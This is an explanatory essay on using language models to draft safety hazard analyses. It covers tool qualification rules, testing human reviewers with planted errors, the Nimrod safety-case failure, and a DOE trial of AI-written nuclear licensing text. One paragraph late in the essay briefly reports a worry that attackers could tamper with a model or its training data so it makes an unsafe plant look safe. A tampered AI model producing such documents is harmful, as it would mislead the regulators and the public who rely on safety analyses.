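The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, explains in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) that a tool capable of introducing an error doesn't need qualification if someone verifies its output independently of the tool. The paper includes requirements among these outputs, so the rule would apply to a model that drafts software requirements.

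The amount of work depends on the tool qualification level (TQL). If a tool turns diagrams into source code for the most critical software and nobody checks the code against the diagrams, it is at TQL-1 and has to meet 76 objectives. Most tools are at TQL-5 and have to meet only 14. They can miss an error but can't introduce one, and the project doesn't need evidence of how they were developed.

The table of levels in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) puts checking tools at TQL-4 or TQL-5. A company would therefore face fewer objectives if it used a model to look for faults in an engineer's analysis than if it used the same model to write critical requirements without review. It would still have to show that the model does the job, which is hard when the job is finding unknown hazards.

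A compiler usually needs no qualification, because the project tests the compiled software. The project cannot test a hazard analysis by executing it, so the only comparable check is for people to examine it.

These rules are for software, and hazard analysis starts before any software exists. But as the tool vendor LDRA points out, DO-330 states that other fields may use it, including "safety assessment processes". A company could adopt the rule voluntarily for its hazard analysis tool.

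### A tool that writes no code

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts offline tools by their effect on the software that finally runs:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can directly or indirectly contribute to the executable code. Examples in training slides by the certification company UL (2024) include a text editor and some requirements tools.
- T2 tools support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the code.
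- T3 tools produce something that can contribute to the code, directly or indirectly. A compiler is a typical example.

A hazard-drafting tool fits poorly into this scheme. It writes text that engineers then edit, so a project could class it as T1. But if the tool omits UCA-2, engineers may never write the requirement to stop heating in time, and the controller's code will then lack that function. The word "indirectly" could justify T3, although saying that a missing row contributes to code is a stretch. If the missing measure is a mechanical cut-out, no code is involved and the classes don't help.

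AbsInt, another tool vendor, notes that tools in the higher classes, T2 and T3, must have a specification that defines their behaviour. This requirement is hard to meet for a hazard tool. A compiler's specification can define the correct output for each input, but nobody can test whether a hazard tool "finds all the hazards".

Whatever class the project picks, it should ask what would happen if the tool left out a serious hazard and what would catch the omission. A commenter on Iskande's post writes that the people working on the third edition of IEC 61508 are trying to make it more explicit that a project can check a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool. That change would make good evidence about the checking even more important.

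### What the promise of review rests on

A project that avoids tool qualification by promising human review is making a claim about its reviewers' detection rate. The claim may be reasonable if they find 95% of serious errors, but if they find only 50%, the other half end up in a product documented as having tool errors under control.

Projects rarely measure this rate. ISO 26262 doesn't define "high confidence" as a percentage, and the process Wildmoser and colleagues describe uses an estimate. An assessor may therefore see "TD1: a qualified engineer reviews all output" supported only by the engineer's qualifications. Even skilled experts can miss errors for reasons such as complacency and lack of time.

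Responsibility can also become circular. The rules in Tetteh and colleagues' tool require the model to mark every standard it cites for verification, never present its analysis as ready for certification, and recommend that an expert judge compliance. These rules are sensible, but they leave the checking to the reviewer. If the qualification file also relies on the reviewer, someone has to find out how good that review is.

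A redundant tool doesn't solve the problem either. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. Agreement between two models on a row is some evidence that the row is right, but a project would have to measure how much.

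### New rules and proposals

ISO/IEC is preparing a specification for AI in functional safety, TS 22440-1. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for it from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. The last category could include tools that draft hazard analyses. An earlier ISO/IEC technical report, TR 5469 of January 2024, covers similar topics.

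TS 22440-1 was still a draft in spring 2026. The comment period for Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. A project citing any part should check whether it has been published since, because the requirements can change between a draft and the final text.

Siddique says that Annex C of Part 1, which deals with AI-based software tools, classifies a tool's output as correct or incorrect and then addresses whether people can catch the errors. He objects that a plausible but incomplete list of hazards isn't a malfunction under such definitions, even though it can stop the reviewer from noticing what is missing. A committee could answer part of this objection by counting an omission as an incorrect output. The tool's effect on the reviewer would be harder to account for, because it depends on when she sees the draft and how much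 time she has.

Siddique therefore wants standards to qualify the workflow as well as the tool. A project would have to show who worked first on each activity, how well the tool does on comparable tasks, and which entries came from the tool with only light editing. Qualifying the workflow makes sense because the same tool can be fairly safe in one workflow and dangerous in another. But the proposal isn't ready to use as a standard, because the threshold for an acceptable tool depends on values that nobody has measured, and Siddique doesn't specify a test that a workflow must pass.

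In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Fraunhofer researchers Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA, a hazard analysis method, to look for risks in how the model behaves and how engineers interact with it. They propose validation practices and training for engineers, and say these measures still need to be tested in real projects.

STPA suits this problem because it treats the reviewer as a controller who can give unsafe commands. For the water heater, one entry might be "The engineer approves a row while its safeguard relies on the sensor that has failed." The analyst then asks why she might do that. If the reason is that she had 30 seconds per row, more training won't help much.

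Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It probably doesn't apply to a tool that only drafts hazard analyses, because such a tool is neither a safety component of the product nor intended for one of the high-risk uses that the Act lists.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to put known errors into a draft and count how many the reviewer finds. Nobody seems to have published such a test for reviewers of model-written hazard analyses, but a company can run its own.

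Suppose someone plants 20 errors and the reviewer finds 14. She found 70% in this test, but luck matters a lot with so few errors, and the 95% interval for her usual rate runs from about 46% to 88%. If she normally found only 46% of such errors, she would have about a 1 in 40 chance of finding 14 or more. If she normally found 88%, she would have about the same chance of finding 14 or fewer.

For 14 errors found and 6 missed, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.025, 14, 7) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 15, 6) gives the upper one. For F errors found and M missed, the formulas are BETA.INV(0.025, F, M+1) and BETA.INV(0.975, F+1, M). F and M must each be at least 1.

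The interval shrinks slowly as the test gets bigger:

| Errors found | Rate in the test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |

A project that claims high confidence might want to show that its reviewers find at least 90% of errors. To show this with 95% confidence, the reviewers have to find 29 out of 29 errors. Reviewers with a true rate of 90% would do that with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28 errors the probability is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. If the reviewers miss one error, they need to find 45 out of 46.

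Tan mentions a shortcut for tests with no failures: with 95% confidence, the true failure rate is at most about 3 divided by the number of trials. If reviewers catch all of 29 planted errors, their miss rate is therefore at most about 10%. Showing a detection rate of at least 95% requires catching all of 59 planted errors, and showing at least 99% requires catching all of 299.

Good reviewers often fail such a test. Someone who finds 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. A review that fails may still be good enough, but the project hasn't yet shown that it is.

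The result also gives a rough estimate of the real errors left. Suppose the same reviewer found 28 real errors along with the 14 planted ones. If she finds 70% of both kinds, there were about 28 / 0.7 = 40 real errors, and 12 remain. The limits of the interval give a range of about 4 to 33 remaining. That range is too wide to support a claim that the draft is nearly clean, but it would justify a second review.

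The total can hide the most important weakness. The 20 planted errors might break down like this:

| Kind of error | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 5 of 5 |
| Invented fact | 4 of 5 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 3 of 5 |
| Safeguard that wouldn't work | 2 of 5 |

A manager should worry more about the last row than about the 70%. But 2 out of 5 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so she needs more tests of that kind before judging the reviewer.

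### Planting errors that resemble real ones

The test is only useful if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. The best errors to plant are ones the tool made on earlier projects, especially those that a first reviewer missed. Errors a colleague makes up are likely to be too obvious or too clever.

The person who plants the errors has to know the system well and shouldn't be the reviewer. If he changes a sensor fault from "reads too low" to "reads too high" in one row, he should check whether other rows make the error obvious. He should also copy the style of the draft, so that the reviewer can't recognise the altered rows by their wording.

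Planting many errors at once is efficient but can inflate the measured detection rate. If a draft has 4 real errors and someone plants 20 more, the reviewer encounters errors six times as often as usual, which probably makes her more alert. Planting about three per draft is more realistic, but it takes ten drafts to reach 29 planted errors. A company with several projects can combine their results, but the combined rate describes the reviewers as a group and may hide one weak reviewer.

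Reviewers should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. This is fairer than a secret test, and the uncertainty may make them check more carefully. If so, the company should keep planting errors, because reviewers might catch a smaller share of errors than it measured if it stops.

Before the test, the team should decide what counts as finding an error. The reviewer should have to say what is wrong, since she might change a word in the row for some other reason without noticing the error. The team should also count the correct rows she marks as wrong, because otherwise someone who rejected every row would score 100%.

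It should also decide in advance what happens after a poor result. Tan did this in an analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough fell short of criteria fixed before the run, so the stress checks didn't pass and went to an engineer for a decision. For a review, the rule might be that a second engineer rechecks all rows about serious harm if the first finds fewer than 25 out of 29.

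### Removing them afterwards

A planted error left in the analysis could hurt someone, so the team needs a reliable way to remove it. The safest approach is to plant errors only in a copy. The person who runs the test keeps the clean original and a list of every planted change, with the row number and the original and altered text.

After the review, he shows the reviewer the list, and together they transfer her genuine corrections to the original. A script can then search the final version for every planted sentence. They should also look for changes she made because of the planted material. If she believed a planted row about a valve and added a requirement, deleting the row would leave the requirement behind.

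The copy should never go to a supplier or an assessor, and nobody should start design work from it. If the schedule is so tight that people begin using a draft before the reviewer has finished, the team should run the test on an old analysis instead.

### Why this says little about gaps

A reviewer can find all 29 planted misstatements by reading the draft carefully. Finding a hazard that the draft omits takes other work, such as interviewing the caretaker or applying a second method. A score of 29 out of 29 therefore doesn't show that the project's hazard list is complete.

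The team can plant gaps by deleting correct rows, for example everything about freezing. It must also delete the related requirements and renumber the rest, so that nothing in the draft points to the missing part. It can then report how many deleted hazards the reviewer restored, separately from the result for misstatements.

Even this only measures gaps that someone already knows about. Wildmoser and colleagues have the same problem with tool failures. They say completeness is hardly measurable in practice because the real number of failures is usually unknown, so they can only compare the results with a list of known failures. They call this relative completeness.

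A reviewer who restores nine out of ten deleted hazards has shown that she looks for hazards beyond those listed. She would probably find a smaller share of the hazards that nobody has thought of, because the deleted ones were obvious enough for somebody to find. If she restores only two out of ten, there is good reason to doubt that her review catches missing hazards.

### What the review record should contain

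Two FMEA tables can look identical even if one engineer spent a week on hers and another approved hers in an hour. The project therefore needs a record of how the review took place. Tan warns that a recorded acceptance doesn't by itself show that the work is correct, and that requiring review everywhere doesn't establish what the reviewers checked or what they checked it against.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), a paper on data for European train control, proposes a log that records each of the model's suggestions with the result of its check. A mathematical tool does much of the checking in that project. For a hazard analysis, the log would record each of the model's entries, including those the engineer rejected, with her decision and her reason.

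For the holiday house, a full record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | All 60 rows of draft 3, but not the pipes to the old laundry room |
| Tool | The model's name and version, the settings, the prompts and the unedited output |
| Information used | The system description, the sensor's data sheet and five years of repair records |
| Order of work | The reviewer saved her own list of hazards on Monday and opened the draft on Tuesday |
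| Competence | She has maintained water heaters for eight years, and a colleague who knows STPA checked the format |
| Independence | She didn't write the prompts or the draft, and she doesn't report to the project manager |
| Time | Nine hours over three days, two of them spent searching for gaps |
| Decisions | Row 14: changed "too high" to "too low" and replaced the safeguard, with reasons |
| Search for gaps | She interviewed the caretaker and added frost and Legionella |
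| Open doubts | The manufacturer hasn't confirmed how far off a faulty sensor can be |
| Detection tests | Over the last seven drafts, she found 14 of 20 planted misstatements, restored 2 of 5 deleted hazards and wrongly changed 3 correct rows |
| Action after the tests | A second engineer rechecked every row about serious harm and searched for gaps separately |
| Reasons to review again | A new model, sensor, setpoint or type of guest |

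The line on independence needs more than a yes or no. A reviewer who asks the same model whether a row is right may be independent of the author, but she hasn't verified the output independently of the tool. The record should state who wrote the prompts, who edited the draft, whether the reviewer used AI herself, and who could penalise her for a delay.

The record should also mark any rows she added during the review, because someone else has to check those.

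Detection results also go out of date. A new model may make subtler errors than the ones in last year's test, and a reviewer who did well on water heaters may do worse on an industrial boiler. The record should give the date of each test, the model whose errors it used and the type of system. If the test is old, or the current project uses a different model or type of system, the team should treat the recorded rate as a rough guide and start planting errors again.

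## Judging a review from outside

Assessors, regulators and customers usually have to judge a review from its paperwork after it is over. A signature shows who accepted an analysis, but not whether that person read it. The safety case for a British military aircraft went badly wrong in this way years before anyone used a language model to draft one.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated why nobody had dealt with this danger. The UK government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

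RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, finished the year before the aircraft was lost. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the report's summary, describes how three organisations worked on it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, the customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. On paper, the project had an author, a customer who checked the work and an outside reviewer.

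BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. It was the fatal hazard, and it was on the list, but nobody had assessed it properly.

The people who signed off the work relied on what they heard at meetings. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the job was complete. Haddon-Cave concludes that it deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team hadn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry,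 Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The ministry's team then had to decide what to do about the open hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". This made the error harder to see from outside. An assessor will probably ask about an open hazard, but a finished row with an ordinary rating looks like all the others.

The people involved had an attitude similar to automation complacency, although none of them was relying on an AI tool. Many of them assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. They had a warning in November 2004, when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. They could also have drawn on the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, but nobody there took part in the safety case and very few knew it existed.

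An audit might not have helped much. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to look at the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had already made the same complaint to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case was adequate. An auditor of the Nimrod case could have confirmed that the manufacturer wrote it, the customer accepted it and an independent adviser signed it. A careful auditor might also have noticed that the ministry had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

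Opening a random sample of the reports would have been much more effective, and an assessor could have done it in an afternoon. If 40% of the hazards are open, the chance that ten picked at random are all closed is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Even with five, it is only about 8%.

Random samples find common faults well but often miss a single wrong entry. Once the ministry had rated H73, a random sample of 10 hazards from a list of 100 would have included it only one time in ten. To find it reliably, an assessor would have had to read every hazard that could destroy the aircraft, whatever its rating. He could then have asked why anyone would tolerate fuel next to a hot duct in a bay with no fire suppression system.

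Haddon-Cave still thinks safety cases are invaluable. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to find that it is. He also wanted them shorter, and wanted the organisation's own staff to write them with the operators and maintainers. In his experience, consultants often padded them to justify an invoice or add a "thud factor". That padding took the consultants some time, but a language model can now write 200 pages in a day.

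### A licence chapter in a day

The US Department of Energy (2026) announced a trial of this kind on 26 March. Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, wrote a 208-page document in one day. The department says this typically takes a team of people four to six weeks. Microsoft and the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories also took part.

Gordian converted an existing preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department, into the equivalent of one chapter of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A US developer can demonstrate a new reactor under the department's own authorisation but needs an NRC licence to use the design commercially, and the two bodies require different documents.

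Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes how the tool worked. The tool received three documents that experts had written: the preliminary analysis, a safety analysis for the whole Idaho site, and one for a project to test very small reactors. It could also search public regulations and the NRC's document database. For each part of the chapter, it retrieved relevant passages and wrote text that cited them.

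Experts also wrote "skill modules", sets of instructions for each step. The modules required the tool to cite a source for what it wrote, and specified which regulation each part had to satisfy, what each section had to contain and how the tool should check its own work. This is a sensible use of experts because they decided the structure before the tool wrote anything.

A subject-matter expert then reviewed the chapter and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is usually the first version an organisation issues, and organisations differ in how much checking they require before issuing it. The expert may have meant that the chapter was nearly finished, or that it was a decent start. The department sounds more confident in its announcement, where it praises the chapter's "quality, rigor, and depth" and says the expert checked its accuracy, consistency,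 grammar and structure, and looked for missing information.

The tool also listed information missing from the source documents, which is useful because a preliminary analysis is incomplete by nature. A spokesperson said that the gaps in the chapter reflected the inputs and were "not a failure of the tool". That is fair, but only for gaps that someone can find by comparing the sources with the NRC's requirements or with each other. If none of the three documents mentioned a hazard and no requirement named it, the tool would have been unlikely to flag it.

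### Safety limits and operating ranges

Nuclear News also reports that the tool had some difficulty distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range, a weakness that the department's announcement leaves out.

Suppose the water heater's tank normally stays between 55 and 65 °C, its operating range, and the safety limit is 90 °C. The engineer has set a separate cut-out to interrupt the power at 80 °C, because the sensor can be wrong by 2 °C and the water keeps warming for a while after the element switches off.

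A draft might give 90 °C as the top of the operating range. An installer who followed it could set the thermostat to 88 °C, and a sensor error of 2 °C would then take up the whole margin in ordinary use. The cut-out would trip at 80 °C every day, and someone might well remove it to stop the tripping.

The opposite mistake is to give 65 °C as the safety limit. Nobody gets scalded, but the owner has to treat a harmless 66 °C as a violation. After a few of these, he may stop taking the limit seriously. In a reactor, the consequences are more serious, because US rules require the operator to shut the reactor down if it exceeds a safety limit.

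A reviewer could easily miss either mistake when checking citations, because both numbers appear in the heater's documents. Requiring the tool to cite everything doesn't help for the same reason. The reviewer has to know what each number is for. Before reading the draft, an engineer can write a short table of the normal range, cut-out setting and safety limit for each parameter. A script can then find every place where the draft uses one of those numbers, and the engineer can check whether the draft labels it correctly.

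Nuclear News doesn't report how often Gordian made this mistake, in which direction, or whether the expert found every instance.

### What the department didn't publish

Neither the announcement nor the Nuclear News report names the expert or explains whether this person had worked on the project, perhaps by writing some of the instructions. They also omit how many hours the expert spent on the review, how many errors were found, what the expert changed, and whether there was a second reviewer.

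This makes the comparison of one day with four to six weeks hard to interpret. The day covers only the drafting, while the weeks may also include the team's own checks and corrections. A reader also can't tell whether the team's version would have been better.

These omissions are understandable in a proof of concept that wasn't going to be used to build a reactor. Still, the trial supports a narrower claim than the headline makes. It shows that a tool can quickly turn existing safety documents into a plausible first draft, but not how long that draft takes to correct or how many errors would remain after an expert reviewed it.

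The department plans a "reviewing agent" to check drafts against NRC guidance, and a scoring rubric to give a confidence grade for Gordian's performance. These would assess the tool and its output, not the expert. According to Nuclear News, the team also wants a dedicated review tool to record and resolve discrepancies. That could be more useful to outsiders if the team publishes the record.

### Should experts move from drafting to reviewing?

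A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the department's nuclear office intends to use AI to write drafts, which would shift experts' work to refining and reviewing them.

The argument for this starts from how slow and expensive licensing is. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a presentation on work the department funded, compares the $500 million and seven years that one recent application from the reactor company NuScale took with targets of $10 million and 18 months. Dave's team analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95% of the interactions between the NRC and applicants had no blocking issues, and that most of the exchange consisted of requests for information and audits.

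If so much of the process is moving information around, a tool could probably speed it up. But an interaction without a blocking issue may still have been useful, because a regulator's question may have led the applicant to fix a problem before it could block anything. And the interactions that did have blocking issues matter most for safety.

Guerra and Khlaaf published their objections in November 2025, before this trial. They argue that engineers learn about a plant's risks by writing its documents. They also predict that a model could write convincing text with subtle errors, for example about dose limits, and that experts would find these hard to spot. They quote Graydon and Lehman's warning that automating safety arguments changes the human's role in a way that "might set the human up to fail". The confusion between safety limits and operating ranges is very close to the kind of error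 Guerra and Khlaaf predicted.

They also worry about security. A licensing tool needs access to sensitive nuclear data, which could leak. An attacker could tamper with a model or its training data so that it produces documents that make an unsafe plant look safe. A reviewer looking for honest mistakes isn't well prepared to catch this kind of tampering.

The department's best reply is that experts had already done the analysis. An engineer who spends six weeks fitting existing paragraphs into another agency's format probably doesn't learn much about the reactor, and could spend that time on the design. On security, the trial used only open documents, and the next phase would need a secure environment. That reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't rule out tampering.

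The time saving also looks plausible for this kind of job. If the usual team has three people, they would work 480 hours in four 40-hour weeks. An expert who reviewed 208 pages at 30 minutes each would need 104 hours. The review would have to take about 2.3 hours per page to cancel the saving, and a chapter written by people needs a review too. The team size is a guess, and the experts spent an unknown amount of time on the instructions. Still, Guerra and Khlaaf's expectation that careful review would take longer than writing seems unlikely to hold for a conversion.

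Their best reply is that the conversion involved more than reformatting, because somebody had to decide what each number meant, and the tool sometimes had trouble with this. The department's plans also go well beyond conversion. Nuclear News reports that the same system may later generate preliminary safety analyses, the kind of document experts wrote by hand for the trial. If it does, the department could no longer say that experts had already done the thinking.

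Which side has the better argument therefore depends mostly on which document the tool writes. The department does when an applicant's own engineers have written the analysis and the tool only converts it, as long as someone checks every limit. Guerra and Khlaaf do when the tool writes the original analysis.

Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI can get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and that the expert is ultimately responsible. His estimate sounds realistic, but the remaining 10 to 30% could contain most of the dangerous errors and may take a larger share of the work than those figures suggest.

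### When the regulator uses AI too

A company's reviewers may trust their tool too much, but the regulator should still review the application independently. This protection is weaker if the regulator uses a similar tool.

The NRC already uses AI in licensing. Its January 2026 inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, lists SimplifAI, a tool that retrieves and generates text for licensing and oversight work. The agency was also preparing to test commercial models from OpenAI and Google. It says AI is not a substitute for professional judgement. In June, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer said AI was shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

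By November, NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) described AI as strengthening the review of complex licence applications. The NRC is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and says that both mean the same technologies. The new name comes from an executive order of 29 September.

FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* quotes an NRC official who told a symposium in March, "We're always validating". At a workshop in September, the chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said that staff need to know how to validate an output, how to challenge it and when human judgement must prevail. She also wants to judge AI by whether reviewers find information faster, not by how many tools the agency deploys, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. These are good aims, but the NRC would need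 a detection rate to show that its staff achieve them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an application has 100 errors and the applicant's reviewers find 80. If the regulator's staff work independently and find 70% of the remaining 20, then 6 errors get through. If they rely on a tool with the same blind spots as the applicant's and find only 20% of the remaining errors, 16 get through, even though both organisations could truthfully say that an expert had reviewed everything.

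The planned reviewing agent could make this worse. If an applicant uses it to check a draft against NRC guidance and the NRC then runs a similar check, the document will pass again for the same reasons. The NRC would learn more from a reviewer who first lists the hazards and limits she expects and then uses AI to search for them. A tool that can find every mention of a pressure limit in thousands of pages would help her a lot.

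It also matters whether reviewers are independent of the work they judge. FedScoop names the NRC as a partner in the Energy Department's trial, though the department's announcement doesn't, and the team behind the trial wants a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. Early contact helps applicants learn what the regulator expects, but staff who help develop a way of drafting applications probably shouldn't judge the first applications written that way. Stein's warning that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked also applies between organisations.

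The NRC's page on preparing for AI in the nuclear industry, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists no guidance specifically for applicants who draft documents with AI. It refers to an October 2024 assessment in which the agency reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The agency concluded that the existing framework was generally sufficient, though more guidance might help in some areas. The NRC expects to publish a new AI strategy soon, so applicants may want to check again before submitting anything.

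At the workshop, Carusone said that the NRC needs to understand what an applicant's AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. For now, her remarks are a useful guide to what the agency may ask.

The NRC is also preparing a faster route for designs that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorised. Mondaq's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the NRC asked for comments on draft guidance by 18 May. The trial's conversion would be most useful on this route. If the regulator has less time for each application, more depends on how well the applicant has reviewed its own documents.

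### Questions for the assessor

Samantha Fowler, a Wyoming resident who follows nuclear development in her state, raised with Cowboy State Daily the question of who is truly verifying the work. An assessor can break this down into five questions and ask for evidence on each:

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw what first? | The reviewer's own list of hazards, saved before she opened the draft | Everyone started from the draft or from a presentation about it |
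| Which entries came from the tool? | The tool's unedited output, to compare with the final version | The project kept only the final version |
| What did the reviewers change or add? | Each change with its reason, and each hazard the draft didn't contain | They corrected the wording but added no hazards |
| How long did they take? | Hours for each reviewer, and the number of entries or pages | There wasn't enough time to read everything |
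| What detection rate did they show? | Results of tests with planted errors and deleted hazards | The only evidence is the reviewers' qualifications |

The answers are more useful together than separately. If a reviewer changed only 3 of 400 entries, the draft may have been excellent, or she may have stopped paying attention. The hours she spent can help settle which. Six hours would give her 54 seconds per entry, which isn't enough to open a source and trace a mechanism. If she spent 40 hours and recently found 27 of 30 planted errors in a similar draft, the small number of changes is much more reassuring.

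An assessor should also be wary of a large number of changes, because replacing "utilise" with "use" in 200 rows looks like hard work in a log but has no effect on safety. The assessor should count changes to causes, ratings, limits and safeguards separately, and check who added new hazards and where the idea for each came from. An addition that came from a repair record or a conversation with the caretaker is good evidence that the reviewer looked beyond the draft.

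He can test some of the answers by asking the responsible engineer to explain a few of the most serious hazards without looking at the document. For the heater, he might ask which temperature is the safety limit, which is the cut-out setting and why they differ.

The assessor should also check claims against the records behind them. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, warns about safety cases that claim all identified hazards are acceptably mitigated but cite a hazard log that doesn't fully support the claim. The assessor can ask for every open hazard and the history of every serious hazard that has been closed, a request that would have led an assessor of the Nimrod to H73. For each closed hazard, somebody should be able to explain what new evidence justified closing it.

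If the project can't answer these questions, the assessor has no good reason to treat the analysis as reviewed, though it may still be right. Before accepting it, he should ask for a fresh review of at least the entries about serious harm.

He should read the analysis before attending any presentation about it, and talk to people who use or maintain the system. Anyone who phoned the engineers at RAF Kinloss would have found out that nobody had asked them about the Nimrod's safety case.
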